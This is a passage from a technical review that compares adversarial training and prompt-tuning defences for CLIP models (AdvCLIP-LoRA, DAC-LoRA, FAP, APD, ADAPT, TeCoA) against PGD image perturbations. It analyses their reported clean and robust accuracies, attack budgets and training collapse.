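| Setting β to 0 leaves | Ordinary clean training | Ordinary adversarial training |

DAC-LoRA never directly trains the model to match clean images to their correct labels. Clean accuracy has to come from training on the perturbed images, which are close to the clean ones, and from the similarity term. The attack is weak early in the curriculum, so many perturbed images at that stage are nearly clean. This may help preserve clean accuracy as much as the similarity term does.

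The second term is probably weak at β = 1. If an attack lowers an image embedding's cosine similarity with the clean one to 0.98, the similarity loss is only 0.02. But the embedding has moved a distance of 0.2, which can shift the margin between two classes by up to 0.1 if their embeddings are 0.5 apart. At γ = 0.01, that shift can add about 10 to the cross-entropy. The KL term in TRADES uses class probabilities, so the same shift would increase it much more.

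Cosine similarity also penalises movement that doesn't affect any class score. This could be useful if the model must later recognise classes absent from training, since a direction that is harmless for the old classes may matter for the new ones. With a fixed set of classes, the penalty uses some of the LoRA matrices' limited capacity on changes that don't affect accuracy. A test with β = 0 and the same curriculum would show how much the similarity term contributes.

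### AdvLoRA

Ji and colleagues' AdvLoRA combined adversarial training with LoRA before either of these methods did, but for BLIP and larger training sets. It mainly changes the starting values of the low-rank matrices. It groups the parameters of a pre-trained weight matrix into r clusters, where r is the rank. One low-rank matrix then holds the cluster centres, and the other records how the parameters relate to them. A constraint keeps their product close to the distribution of the original weights, and an adaptive rule adjusts the size of the updates.

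This initialization is meant to start adversarial training from directions that already matter in the pre-trained model, whereas standard LoRA starts with a random A. However, BA then no longer starts at zero, so unless the method compensates, the adapted model doesn't begin as an exact copy of the original. This is a greater risk in few-shot training because there is little data to repair any damage.

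AdvLoRA is also tested on different tasks, including retrieval, where the model has to find the text that matches an image or vice versa. An attack succeeds if it pushes the right match down the ranking, and the candidates are individual captions or images instead of a short list of class descriptions. Training uses many captioned images rather than 1 to 16 labelled images per class. AdvLoRA is therefore evidence that low-rank matrices can learn some robustness when data is plentiful, but its scores can't serve as a baseline for AdvCLIP-LoRA or DAC-LoRA. Its clustered starting point could be tried on CLIP in the few-shot setting, and comparing it with the usual random A and zero B would only require changing the initial values.

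## What the adversarial LoRA experiments measured

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the models with PGD-20 at 2/255 in the first version of their AdvCLIP-LoRA paper and used PGD-100 in the September 2025 revision. All the AdvCLIP-LoRA figures below come from the first version, where robust accuracy means accuracy under PGD-20.

The first version covers eight datasets, two architectures (ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32) and training sets of 1, 4 and 16 shots. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, which may be too few because the results of adversarial training on small datasets can vary widely between runs. When Zhou and colleagues tested 16-shot adversarial prompt tuning on Flowers102, one baseline averaged 36.70% robust accuracy with a spread of ±25.23 points, although the spread for their own method was only ±0.86. If a LoRA model varied as much as that baseline, an average of three runs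 would typically be off by about 15 points.

### The effect of τ on ImageNet

These are the first version's results, in percent, for ViT-B/16 with 16 shots on ImageNet and different numbers of inner updates τ. The last column gives the estimated training compute in passes through the image encoder.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Passes per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-LoRA, undefended | 73.41 | 5.51 | 1 |
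| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 1 | 72.03 | 30.24 | 2 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 4 | 71.69 | 50.08 | 5 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 10 | 67.00 | 57.56 | 11 |

The undefended model's clean accuracy is within 0.2 points of what Zanella and Ben Ayed reported for the same setting, so the baseline looks sound.

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the first few inner updates. The first update adds almost 25 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Raising the number of updates, τ, from 1 to 4 adds another 20 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Going from 4 to 10 adds only 7.5 points, lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points and more than doubles the training computation.

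Whether τ = 10 is worth using depends on how often the model is attacked. If an attacker alters a share q of the images, overall accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. τ = 4 gives higher overall accuracy than the undefended model once q exceeds about 4%, but τ = 10 outperforms τ = 4 only once q exceeds about 39%.

The τ = 10 model also has almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet as CLIP before any adaptation, which is 66.7%. Training on sixteen labelled images per class normally raises that figure by about seven points. The τ = 10 model loses almost all of that gain and improves only in robustness. That may be worthwhile, but comparing the model with zero-shot CLIP describes the result better than reporting a six-point loss relative to CLIP-LoRA.

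The best τ probably differs between datasets. On Food101, increasing τ from 4 to 6 inner updates raised robust accuracy by seven points and lowered clean accuracy by only about half a point.

### The effect of the number of shots

With one shot per class, the same τ = 10 setting does much worse on ImageNet, with 42.88% clean accuracy and 22.38% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 24 points lower than CLIP's was before training. Under attack, the model keeps about half of its clean accuracy, compared with 86% for the 16-shot model.

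Ordinary adaptation is far less sensitive to the number of examples than adversarial training is. Undefended CLIP-LoRA gains 3.2 points on ImageNet when the number of shots rises from 1 to 16, while adversarial training with τ = 10 gains 24 points of clean accuracy and 35 points of robust accuracy from the same increase.

On DTD, the dataset of textures, robust accuracy for ViT-B/16 at τ = 10 is 6.14% with one shot, 44.48% with four and 58.69% with sixteen. Nearly three quarters of the total gain comes between one shot and four. DTD has 47 classes, so the training sets contained 47, 188 and 752 images. The one-shot model is no more robust than undefended CLIP-LoRA, which has 6.68% robust accuracy with four shots.

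Some of this gain may come from longer training. If AdvCLIP-LoRA follows CLIP-LoRA's rule of 500 weight updates per shot, a 16-shot model gets 8,000 weight updates, compared with 500 for a one-shot model. At τ = 10, the perturbation gets 80,000 updates compared with 5,000. Training a one-shot model for 8,000 weight updates would show how much the extra images matter by themselves, but it could also make that model worse, since it would see the same 47 texture images many more times.

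*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* provides a comparison from outside LoRA, with results for adversarially tuned text prompts on Caltech101 at several training-set sizes. Going from 1 to 16 shots raised clean and robust accuracy by 24 to 25 points each. Going from 16 shots to the full training set raised clean accuracy by another 3.2 points and robust accuracy by another 8.3.

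### Why few examples limit robustness more than clean accuracy

CLIP already classifies many clean images correctly before adaptation, so the few-shot examples only have to adjust a working classifier. But CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness, so the LoRA matrices have to learn it from the labelled images alone, and they may damage the pre-trained features in the process.

Small errors in what the model learns also do more harm under attack. Consider a linear classifier that works directly on the 150,528 pixel values of a CLIP-sized image. Suppose training on a small dataset leaves an error of size s in every weight, with random signs. On a clean image, these errors mostly cancel. If pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, the class score shifts by about

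0.25 × √150,528 × s ≈ 97s

An attacker can choose the sign of each pixel change to match the sign of the error, so nothing cancels. At a budget of 2/255, the errors alone let the attacker shift the score by

(2/255) × 150,528 × s ≈ 1,181s

This is about twelve times as much. Errors of this kind typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so making them equally harmless under attack would take roughly 150 (12²) times as many examples.

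LoRA's errors aren't independent across pixels, and CLIP isn't linear, so the factor of 150 doesn't apply directly here. But the same imbalance should exist in any model with many inputs. An error in a direction along which ordinary images rarely vary has little effect on clean accuracy, but an attacker can still move an image in that direction.

### Differences between datasets

At 16 shots, Flowers102 and Food101 have training sets of almost the same size, with 1,632 images from 102 classes and 1,616 images from 101 classes. But with ViT-B/16 and τ = 4, AdvCLIP-LoRA has 83.88% robust accuracy on Flowers102 and 48.56% on Food101. ImageNet has about ten times as many classes and training images, and its robust accuracy is 50.08%, close to that of Food101.

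The Flowers102 model is 13 points more accurate on clean images than the Food101 model, which explains only part of the 35-point gap between the two datasets. The other 22 points may arise because adapted CLIP separates the flower species by wider margins, so a perturbation of the same size pushes fewer images across a boundary. Comparing the distributions of margins on clean test images would help check this.

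An average over datasets depends heavily on which ones it includes. A method tested on Flowers102 and Caltech101 will look much more robust than the same method tested on Food101 and DTD, even with the same τ, attack and number of shots.

### The September 2025 revision

In the revision, Ghiasvand and colleagues now attack with PGD-100 and compare AdvCLIP-LoRA with adversarial prompt tuning. They claim state-of-the-art results in few-shot classification, in tests on new classes and in transfer to other datasets. The robust accuracies appear far lower than those in the first version.

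If PGD-20 had nearly converged, another 80 steps would lower accuracy only slightly. A large drop would mean either that the first attack was far from converged or that something else changed, such as the step size, the pixel scale, the training budget or τ. The ranking of the methods could still be correct in both versions, but their robust accuracies aren't comparable.

Results for undefended models also suggest that the first version's attack was weak. On ImageNet, its CLIP-LoRA model for ViT-B/16 keeps 5.51% accuracy at 2/255, while Zhou and colleagues' zero-shot ViT-B/32 keeps only 1.57% at 1/255. On Caltech101, the first version's four-shot CLIP-LoRA model keeps 29.19% at 2/255, and the zero-shot model keeps 26.23% at 1/255. Doubling the budget should substantially lower an undefended model's accuracy. The architectures differ, and training on clean images may have widened some margins.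 But an attack on normalised inputs would produce the same pattern, because a nominal 2/255 would then be only about 0.5/255 in pixel terms. Vanishing gradients would also produce it if adaptation had made the models very confident.

The first version also compares AdvCLIP-LoRA with prompt tuning, but it takes the prompt-tuning figures from *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which reports accuracy under PGD-100. A method tested with 20 steps has an advantage over one tested with 100, so the revised comparison is fairer in using PGD-100 for AdvCLIP-LoRA too.

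A citation of the 57.56% figure for ImageNet therefore needs to include both the version and the attack. The exact number matters for claims about how much accuracy remains under attack, but not for the claim that AdvCLIP-LoRA makes CLIP much more robust than plain LoRA, since the gap in the first version is 52 points.

### DAC-LoRA's results and their test budget

Umrajkar tested DAC-LoRA, which gradually strengthens the attack used in training, on four datasets with four shots per class. The comparison includes CLIP-LoRA, trained on clean images, and PGD-LoRA, trained against an attack of fixed strength. The table gives each method's clean accuracy, then its robust accuracy, in percent.

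| Architecture | Dataset | Clean, CLIP-LoRA | Clean, PGD-LoRA | Clean, DAC-LoRA | Robust, CLIP-LoRA | Robust, PGD-LoRA | Robust, DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Caltech101 | 95.16 | 82.60 | 94.20 | 29.19 | 61.01 | 72.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | DTD | 63.73 | 37.59 | 55.20 | 6.68 | 19.50 | 31.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Oxford Pets | 80.99 | 4.80 | 81.98 | 10.08 | 3.24 | 44.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | UCF101 | 80.44 | 1.14 | 71.85 | 4.00 | 1.14 | 37.75 |
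| ViT-B/32 | Caltech101 | 93.58 | 82.64 | 91.36 | 41.19 | 58.99 | 71.03 |
| ViT-B/32 | DTD | 60.10 | 36.82 | 47.99 | 10.10 | 17.79 | 29.37 |
| ViT-B/32 | Oxford Pets | 85.36 | 3.05 | 78.33 | 11.78 | 2.92 | 36.77 |
| ViT-B/32 | UCF101 | 74.55 | 0.93 | 65.08 | 7.89 | 0.69 | 33.33 |

DAC-LoRA has the highest robust accuracy in every row. On ViT-B/16 it averages 46.6%, compared with 12.5% for CLIP-LoRA. Umrajkar presents the method as a proof of concept and doesn't claim that it beats the best existing defences.

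The supplement is inconsistent about the attack budget. It describes the main comparison as using PGD with 20 iterations at a budget of 8/255, but a second table repeats DAC-LoRA's robust accuracies from the first table and labels them as results at 2/255.

The main results more likely use the smaller budget, 2/255. The second table reports separate results at 8/255, which are lower in every row. If the main results were also at 8/255, models trained at 2/255 would resist that attack better than models trained at 8/255. CLIP-LoRA's robust accuracies for ViT-B/16 also match those in the first version of AdvCLIP-LoRA, where the PGD budget is 2/255.

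Some undefended models have suspiciously high accuracy under attack, even at 2/255. CLIP-LoRA on ViT-B/32 keeps 41.19% accuracy on Caltech101, 15 points more than Zhou and colleagues' zero-shot model with the same architecture at half the perturbation budget. A weak attack could have inflated the figures for all three methods.

On DTD, the first version of AdvCLIP-LoRA has higher robust accuracy than DAC-LoRA under what seems to be the same nominal attack. With ViT-B/16 and τ = 10, AdvCLIP-LoRA reaches 44.48% at four shots and 58.69% at sixteen, compared with 31.44% and 41.78% for DAC-LoRA. These results don't establish which method is better, because the two may have used different training budgets and τ = 10 can substantially lower clean accuracy, as it did on ImageNet. A useful comparison would match the training budgets and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for several settings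 of each method.

### The Oxford Pets baseline and the cost in clean accuracy

Umrajkar's CLIP-LoRA results for ViT-B/16 match the four-shot results in AdvCLIP-LoRA's first version to two decimal places, except for clean accuracy on Oxford Pets, which is 80.99% in Umrajkar's table and 89.99% in the first version. The ViT-B/32 results differ slightly between the two papers.

The baseline figure matters because Oxford Pets is the only dataset where DAC-LoRA seems to improve clean accuracy. Its 81.98% is a gain of one point over a baseline of 80.99%, but a loss of eight points if the baseline is 89.99%.

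The higher baseline fits the rest of the table better. Undefended ViT-B/16 is more accurate than undefended ViT-B/32 on the other three datasets, but a baseline of 80.99% would make it more than four points less accurate on Oxford Pets. With the higher baseline, DAC-LoRA also reduces accuracy by similar amounts on the two architectures, 8.0 points on ViT-B/16 and 7.0 on ViT-B/32.

Umrajkar claims that DAC-LoRA improves robustness without significantly compromising clean accuracy. That is true of Caltech101, where clean accuracy falls by one point on ViT-B/16 and two on ViT-B/32. The claim is hard to defend for DTD and UCF101, where it falls by 8.5 to 12.1 points. On UCF101 with ViT-B/16, the model misclassifies 28.2% of clean images, up from 19.6%.

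Over all four datasets, clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 falls by an average of 4.3 points with the lower Oxford Pets baseline and 6.5 with the higher one. On ViT-B/32 it falls by 7.7 points. Robust accuracy rises by an average of 34.1 points on ViT-B/16 and 24.9 on ViT-B/32. A user might well accept this tradeoff, but the loss of clean accuracy is substantial.

More labelled images reduce the drop in clean accuracy but don't eliminate it. With 16 shots, DAC-LoRA reaches 75.10% clean accuracy on UCF101 using ViT-B/16, still five percentage points below CLIP-LoRA with four shots.

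### More shots helped DAC-LoRA only at the smaller budget

DAC-LoRA's second table varies both the number of shots and the budget. Umrajkar trained and tested the models at the same budget, so the two columns for each number of shots come from different models. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Architecture | Dataset | 4 shots, 2/255 | 16 shots, 2/255 | 4 shots, 8/255 | 16 shots, 8/255 |
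|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Caltech101 | 72.86 | 80.00 | 65.27 | 60.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | DTD | 31.44 | 41.78 | 22.93 | 22.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | Oxford Pets | 44.45 | 53.45 | 27.45 | 21.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | UCF101 | 37.75 | 47.29 | 26.38 | 26.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | Caltech101 | 71.03 | 76.92 | 60.53 | 57.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | DTD | 29.37 | 39.60 | 20.51 | 20.69 |
| ViT-B/32 | Oxford Pets | 36.77 | 46.12 | 21.04 | 16.60 |
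| ViT-B/32 | UCF101 | 33.33 | 41.90 | 22.20 | 21.54 |

At 2/255, using four times as many images raises robust accuracy by about nine points on average, but clean accuracy by only four or five. This agrees with AdvCLIP-LoRA's results, in which robust accuracy is also more sensitive than clean accuracy to the amount of data.

At 8/255, robust accuracy is lower with 16 shots than with 4 in seven of the eight rows, by up to six points. The training schedule may be responsible. If each of the 500 iterations is one weight update, the model trains on 64,000 images, counting repeats, at either number of shots, so it trains on each image only a quarter as often at 16 shots. That may have been enough to learn resistance to small perturbations but not to large ones. Alternatively, the low-rank matrices may have too little capacity to resist large perturbations on so many different images. Training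 the 16-shot models four times as long would help separate these explanations.

Umrajkar reports only one clean accuracy for each number of shots, although clean accuracy should differ between models trained at different perturbation budgets. The four-shot values match those in the main comparison, so they presumably come from the models trained at 2/255. The loss of clean accuracy from training at 8/255 is therefore unknown.

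### The collapse of fixed-strength training

PGD-LoRA's accuracy is close to chance on two of the four datasets. On UCF101 with ViT-B/16, it scores 1.14% on both clean and attacked images, while guessing among the 101 classes would score 0.99%. DAC-LoRA scores 71.85% on clean images and 37.75% under attack on the same dataset and architecture. On Oxford Pets, which has 37 classes, PGD-LoRA scores 4.80% on clean images and 3.24% under attack, while guessing would score 2.7%.

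A model that gives the same answer for every image would have equal accuracy with and without the attack, because no attack can change its predictions. Such a model is useless even though its ratio of robust to clean accuracy is 100%, so the ratio means little unless the clean accuracy is also reasonable.

The training loss can favour such a model. If it gives all 101 classes equal probability, the cross-entropy is ln 101, or about 4.6, whatever the attacker does. The cross-entropy is about 10 when a wrong class leads by 0.10 in cosine similarity. Early in training, making all the predictions alike could therefore cut the loss by more than half, while learning robust features would take much longer.

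LoRA in the text encoder can easily stop the model from distinguishing the classes by making their embeddings nearly identical. It would then be difficult for the image encoder to recover, because its gradient depends on the differences between class embeddings and would carry almost no information about which images belong to which class. A gradual curriculum might prevent this collapse by keeping the early losses low enough that treating the classes alike would never reduce them much. Umrajkar doesn't test this explanation, but the distances between class embeddings in a collapsed model would be easy to measure.

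The results show only that fixed-strength training collapsed under one set of settings. They don't establish Umrajkar's conclusion that the curriculum is crucial for stable training, because a smaller learning rate, a short period of clean training or a gradual increase in ε might have prevented the collapse just as well. The supplement doesn't give PGD-LoRA's budget, number of steps or learning rate, and it doesn't make clear whether PGD-LoRA's loss includes DAC-LoRA's similarity term.

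PGD-LoRA collapsed on the same two datasets with both architectures, which suggests that an unlucky seed wasn't the only cause. Training-set size doesn't explain the pattern, since Oxford Pets has the fewest training images of the four datasets (148) and UCF101 has about as many as Caltech101. Initial robustness doesn't explain it either, because undefended CLIP-LoRA is more robust on Oxford Pets than on DTD, where PGD-LoRA didn't collapse. Adversarial training with LoRA may be difficult more generally, since Ji and colleagues also list plain LoRA among the methods that aren't robust in their comparison of adversarial adaptation methods for BLIP.

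But AdvCLIP-LoRA is strong evidence that a curriculum isn't necessary. It keeps τ constant during training, and the first version of the paper reports 44.48% robust accuracy on DTD with four shots and ViT-B/16. PGD-LoRA reaches 19.50% in the same setting. Even where PGD-LoRA didn't collapse, it lost 26 points of clean accuracy on DTD and 13 on Caltech101, so its settings may have been poor for all four datasets.

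DAC-LoRA also trains against full-length attacks once its threshold reaches zero. In Umrajkar's training curves for ViT-B/16, clean accuracy stays high and stable on all four datasets as the attack gets stronger. A model that has already learned some robustness can therefore train against a strong attack without its clean accuracy collapsing. The danger seems to come from combining a strong attack with an undefended model, and possibly with too high a learning rate.

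A direct test would set c_max, DAC-LoRA's starting threshold, to zero and change nothing else, so that every attack runs for its full length from the first batch. PGD-LoRA may already be that experiment, but the supplement doesn't confirm it. Repeating the test with several learning rates and seeds would show whether the curriculum prevents a failure that ordinary tuning can't fix, or mainly makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Lower sensitivity would still be useful in few-shot work, where there are few spare labelled images for tuning.

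## How prompts, LoRA and robust encoders compare under attack

The LoRA methods change weights inside both of CLIP's encoders, while adversarial prompt tuning freezes those weights and trains extra input tokens. On standard CLIP, robust accuracy depends heavily on which encoder gets the tokens. It also depends on whether the encoder was adversarially trained before the few-shot training.

### Why text prompts alone don't protect standard CLIP

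Trained text prompts change the class embeddings t₁ to t_K and nothing else. If an attack moves an image's embedding from z to z′, the margin between the correct class y and a wrong class j changes by

(z′ − z) · (t_y − t_j)

Text tuning can produce class embeddings for which this change is small compared with the clean margin, but it doesn't affect which embeddings z′ the attacker can reach. If a perturbed cat image can have the same embedding as a dog image, no text prompt can classify both correctly. The same limit would apply to LoRA matrices placed only in the text encoder.

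APT, which Li, Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains text prompts to lower the cross-entropy on perturbed images. Luo and colleagues tested it, as APT-T, on standard CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder and 16 shots. Over 11 datasets it averaged 74.42% clean accuracy but only 3.86% robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255. Zero-shot ViT-B/16 averages about 65% on clean images, so the prompts had learned the tasks, but the model was still roughly as easy to attack as undefended CLIP.

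APT-T's robust accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 64 shots, while it rose for every other method in the study. In their tests of FAP, Zhou and colleagues also found that adversarially trained text prompts kept good clean accuracy but did not become more robust with more examples.

These tests are harder than the setting APT was designed for, because they use a standard image encoder. As Luo and colleagues point out, APT relies on an encoder that has already been adversarially fine-tuned. The 3.86% therefore reflects what text prompts can do for a standard encoder, and is weak evidence of how APT performs when used as intended.

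### What trained image tokens change

Image prompts can reduce the encoder's sensitivity because they take part in its attention layers. In each layer, a patch's new representation includes a weighted average of values from all tokens. Suppose the trained tokens receive a share s of the attention. For one attention head, the output is then

(1 − s) · o + s · p

where o is the output without the trained tokens and p is the average of their values. A perturbation that changes the patch values has its effect on this output scaled down by 1 − s. The protection is incomplete, because s itself depends on the pixels and because each layer also passes the patches' old representations forward unchanged. LoRA has a more direct route, since it changes the matrices that process every patch.

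Luo and colleagues varied the location of the prompts and the training loss separately, which makes it possible to compare their effects. These are the average robust accuracies, in percent, for standard ViT-B/16 on the same 11 datasets with 16 shots and PGD-100 at 1/255:

| Trained prompts | Cross-entropy on perturbed images | APD's distillation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.86 | 4.11 |
| Image | 39.72 | 42.33 |
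| Image and text | 43.78 | 48.38 |

Training image prompts instead of text prompts adds 36 to 38 points. Training both adds another four to six, and the better loss adds at most 4.6. The first comparison also changes prompt depth, because APT-T's text prompts sit at the input layer while the image prompts extend through deeper layers. But deeper text prompts still wouldn't change the image embeddings.

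Image prompts give much higher robust accuracy when more layers have trained tokens. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of layers in FAP, their joint image and text prompt method, on 16-shot Stanford Cars. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 19.0% with tokens in two layers, 49.5% with six and 57.3% with twelve, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.6% with two layers to 84.0% with twelve. Lengthening the prompts from 2 to 12 tokens made much less difference, raising robust accuracy from 56.9% to 61.8%.

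Joint prompts don't always transfer better than image prompts. After 16-shot training on ImageNet, the cross-entropy model with joint prompts is half a point more robust on ImageNet than the one with image prompts alone. But on four variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and artistic renditions, it averages 15.7%, compared with 17.9% for image prompts. The trained text prompts may fit the original photographs too closely.

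The number of trained parameters explains little of the difference between these methods under attack. FAP trains about 420,000 parameters, more than twice as many as CLIP-LoRA's 184,000. Sixteen text tokens have only 8,192, but their 3.86% result depends more on where those parameters are than on how few there are.

### FAP's clean and adversarial terms

Cross-entropy on perturbed images asks the prompts to learn the task and resist attacks from the same few examples. FAP separates the two aims. For a clean image x and its perturbed version x̃, its loss is

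L = CE(x, y) + λ · (1 + cos(z, z̃)) · KL(p(x), p(x̃))

The first term trains the model to classify the clean image. The KL divergence keeps the class probabilities stable under attack, as in TRADES. The factor multiplying it is largest when the clean and perturbed image embeddings z and z̃ point in the same direction, so training the prompts on this loss tends to keep those embeddings apart.

This is the opposite of DAC-LoRA's similarity term, which pulls the two embeddings together. Zhou and colleagues argue that without the factor, the model can lower its loss by making the training perturbations very weak. In their plots, some perturbed embeddings are close to clean ones without it.

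FAP's ablation suggests that the factor matters less than the rest of the loss. It uses standard ViT-B/32, with 16 shots on half of each dataset's classes and PGD-100 at 1/255. Replacing cross-entropy on perturbed images with the clean term and the KL divergence raised clean accuracy on the trained classes from 57.96% to 71.20%, and robust accuracy from 30.10% to 37.70%. Adding the factor raised robust accuracy by another 1.45 points, which could be noise because FAP's robust accuracy varied by about ±2.15 points between random seeds.

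Averaged over three seeds and 11 datasets, FAP reached 70.52% clean and 38.05% robust accuracy on the trained classes. The best baseline for robustness, AdvVLP, reached 58.95% and 32.37%. On classes not seen in training, FAP led in robust accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points, 21.86% to 21.61%.

Part of FAP's advantage is that it trains reliably. In a separate 16-shot test on all classes of each dataset, the image-prompt baseline AdvVP had 1.07% clean accuracy on Food101, where guessing would give 0.99%. An average that includes such a failure makes FAP look better but is weak evidence about image prompts in general, especially since AdvVP puts its tokens only at the input.

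Zhou and colleagues studied two training failures that resemble the collapse of PGD-LoRA. In one, the text prompts made the class scores for clean and perturbed images equal, so the adversarial part of the loss fell to zero early in training while the clean part stayed high. They prevented this by deriving the text tokens from the image tokens, which gives the text less freedom. In the other, on 8-shot DTD with cross-entropy on perturbed images alone, the loss stopped falling soon after training began. Tuning the prompts on clean images before starting adversarial training restored both clean and robust accuracy.

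These results show that a period of clean training can prevent this kind of failure without a curriculum of attack strengths, but they don't prove that PGD-LoRA failed for the same reason.

### APD's clean teacher

APD uses two copies of standard CLIP, each with its own image and text prompts. One copy, the teacher, sees clean images. The other, the student, sees perturbed versions of them and learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. Their losses are

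Student: KL(S(x̃), T(x))

Teacher: CE(T(x), y) + β · KL(T(x), S(x̃))

Here S and T are the two models' predictions. PGD computes each perturbation on the student, using cross-entropy with the true label. The student's own loss contains no label, so it learns the task through the teacher. The second term in the teacher's loss moves the teacher's predictions towards what the student can match. After training, the user keeps only the student.

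FAP also matches predictions on perturbed images to predictions on clean ones, but it uses the same prompts for both, so making the perturbed predictions more stable can make the clean ones worse. In APD, the teacher has separate prompts, and β controls how much the student's feedback affects them. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 0.2. Above 0.4, the student's feedback had too much weight, and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

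Luo and colleagues write APD's softmax without a temperature, which amounts to γ = 1. With 100 classes, a class leading all the others by 0.3 in cosine similarity would then get a probability of only 1.3%, and the teacher's predictions would carry very little information. The code almost certainly uses a smaller γ, so anyone reproducing APD should check the value.

On standard ViT-B/16 with 16 shots, APD and FAP have almost the same average clean accuracy over the 11 datasets, 75.73% and 75.34%. Under PGD-100, APD leads by an average of 3.13 points, which falls to 2.1 points without EuroSAT, where it leads by 13.7. FAP is ahead on Stanford Cars.

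Luo and colleagues ran FAP themselves, with the same starting weights and attack as APD, so this is a much better comparison than one between separate papers. But they used 16-token prompts and trained for 50 epochs, whereas FAP's original recipe uses 2 tokens and 10 epochs. Sixteen tokens was the best length for APD in an ablation averaged over the same 11 datasets. They also don't report the spread over random seeds. APD is probably the better method in this setting, but FAP might close some of the gap with settings chosen for it.

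### Starting from an encoder trained against attacks

A few-shot method can also inherit robustness from its starting weights. Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-image contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It adversarially trains CLIP on a large labelled dataset such as ImageNet, updating the image encoder to move each perturbed image's embedding back towards the correct class description.

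FARE also trains the image encoder against attacks, but without labels or class descriptions. It trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of perturbed images close to those the original CLIP gave their clean versions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TAME* that this makes larger models built on CLIP, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, more robust without retraining. These models can use the new encoder because its embeddings stay close to the original CLIP's.

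This kind of training works better with more data. In Zhou, Bai and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning with TeCoA on ImageNet raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 0.79% to 41.47%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 3.88%. Under a second attack, which changes the class words as well as the pixels, TeCoA trained on one image per class had 1.77% accuracy, about the same as the original CLIP's 1.75%. Accuracy rose to 2.55% with five images per class and about 12% with the full training set. Results under this combined attack can't be compared with those under image-only PGD, but they suggest that updating the whole encoder on a few images per class adds little robustness.

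Chen and colleagues start few-shot adaptation from TeCoA weights, and APT's original setup also started from a robust encoder. The main experiments for FAP, APD, AdvCLIP-LoRA and DAC-LoRA start from standard CLIP. Chen and colleagues also reran APT and FAP from the TeCoA weights. The table gives their averages over 11 datasets, in percent, for ViT-B/32 with 16 shots and PGD-100 at 4/255. Training used half of each dataset's classes, and the "new" columns cover the other half.

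| Method | Few-shot training changes | Clean, trained classes | Robust, trained classes | Clean, new classes | Robust, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Nothing | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | Text prompts | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | Text prompts | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| FAP | Image and text prompts | 58.00 | 27.96 | 39.77 | 16.17 |
| ADAPT-M | Image and text prompts | 56.82 | 28.52 | 41.39 | 17.76 |

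FAP beat text-only prompts by 41 points on standard CLIP, but here it beats them by only about half a point on the trained classes. The two studies differ in budget and architecture, but each tested the methods side by side, and such a large difference between the gaps is hard to explain without the starting weights. When an attack can move the image embedding only a short way, well-placed class embeddings are often enough to keep the prediction correct.

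More than half of APT's robust accuracy on the trained classes was present before few-shot training, since TeCoA with hand-written descriptions had 14.62%. With one shot, nearly all of the robust accuracy comes from the starting weights. In a separate test on all classes at the same budget, one-shot ADAPT was 1.9 points more robust than TeCoA, and one-shot APT was about one point more robust.

On new classes, few-shot training can reduce the robustness that the weights already had. APT lost about a third of TeCoA's robust accuracy, with a drop from 22.36% to 5.33% on EuroSAT. FAP and ADAPT roughly preserved the starting level, and only ADAPT-M exceeded it by more than a percentage point.

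Robust starting weights have drawbacks that few-shot accuracy doesn't show. TeCoA's clean accuracies of 44.51% and 42.16% are far below the 61.91% that standard zero-shot ViT-B/32 averages on the same 11 datasets, even though TeCoA chose among only half the classes, which should be easier. The 16-shot count also leaves out the large labelled dataset used to make the encoder robust. If that dataset was all of ImageNet, the encoder had already been trained on the ImageNet classes that were "new" to the prompts.

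### ADAPT's target and decoy prompts

ADAPT is designed to keep text prompts from losing robustness on new classes. Chen and colleagues train one target prompt, which the user keeps, and a small pool of decoy prompts meant to absorb features that help only on the training classes.

For each batch, PGD perturbs the images to raise the target prompt's loss. ADAPT then picks a decoy at random and trains it to classify the perturbed images while moving its class embeddings away from those of the hand-written descriptions. The target prompt also learns to classify them, with two extra penalties:

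L = CE(x̃, y) + β · ‖t − t_H‖₁ + λ · cos²(t̄, d̄)

The first penalty keeps the target's class embeddings t close to the hand-written ones, t_H. The second pushes the target's average class embedding t̄ towards a right angle with the decoy's average, d̄. ADAPT-M applies the same idea to joint image and text prompts.

Imposing this constraint on the averages is odd, because a component shared by all the class embeddings adds the same amount to every class score and cancels in the softmax. Predictions depend only on the differences between class embeddings, which the second penalty doesn't restrict directly. The penalty may still affect these differences, because all the classes share the same trained tokens.

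The ablation supports ADAPT's simpler penalty, which keeps prompts near the hand-written descriptions, more clearly than its right-angle penalty. Robust accuracy on new classes is 15.65% for full ADAPT, 12.54% without the simpler penalty, 13.16% without the right-angle penalty and 14.75% without the decoy pool. According to the equations, the decoys affect the target only through the right-angle penalty, so removing either one should have the same effect. If "without the decoy pool" means no decoys at all, the 1.6-point difference between the last two results indicates how much results vary between training runs, and the decoys' benefit is uncertain. If it means one decoy instead of several, the figures are consistent.

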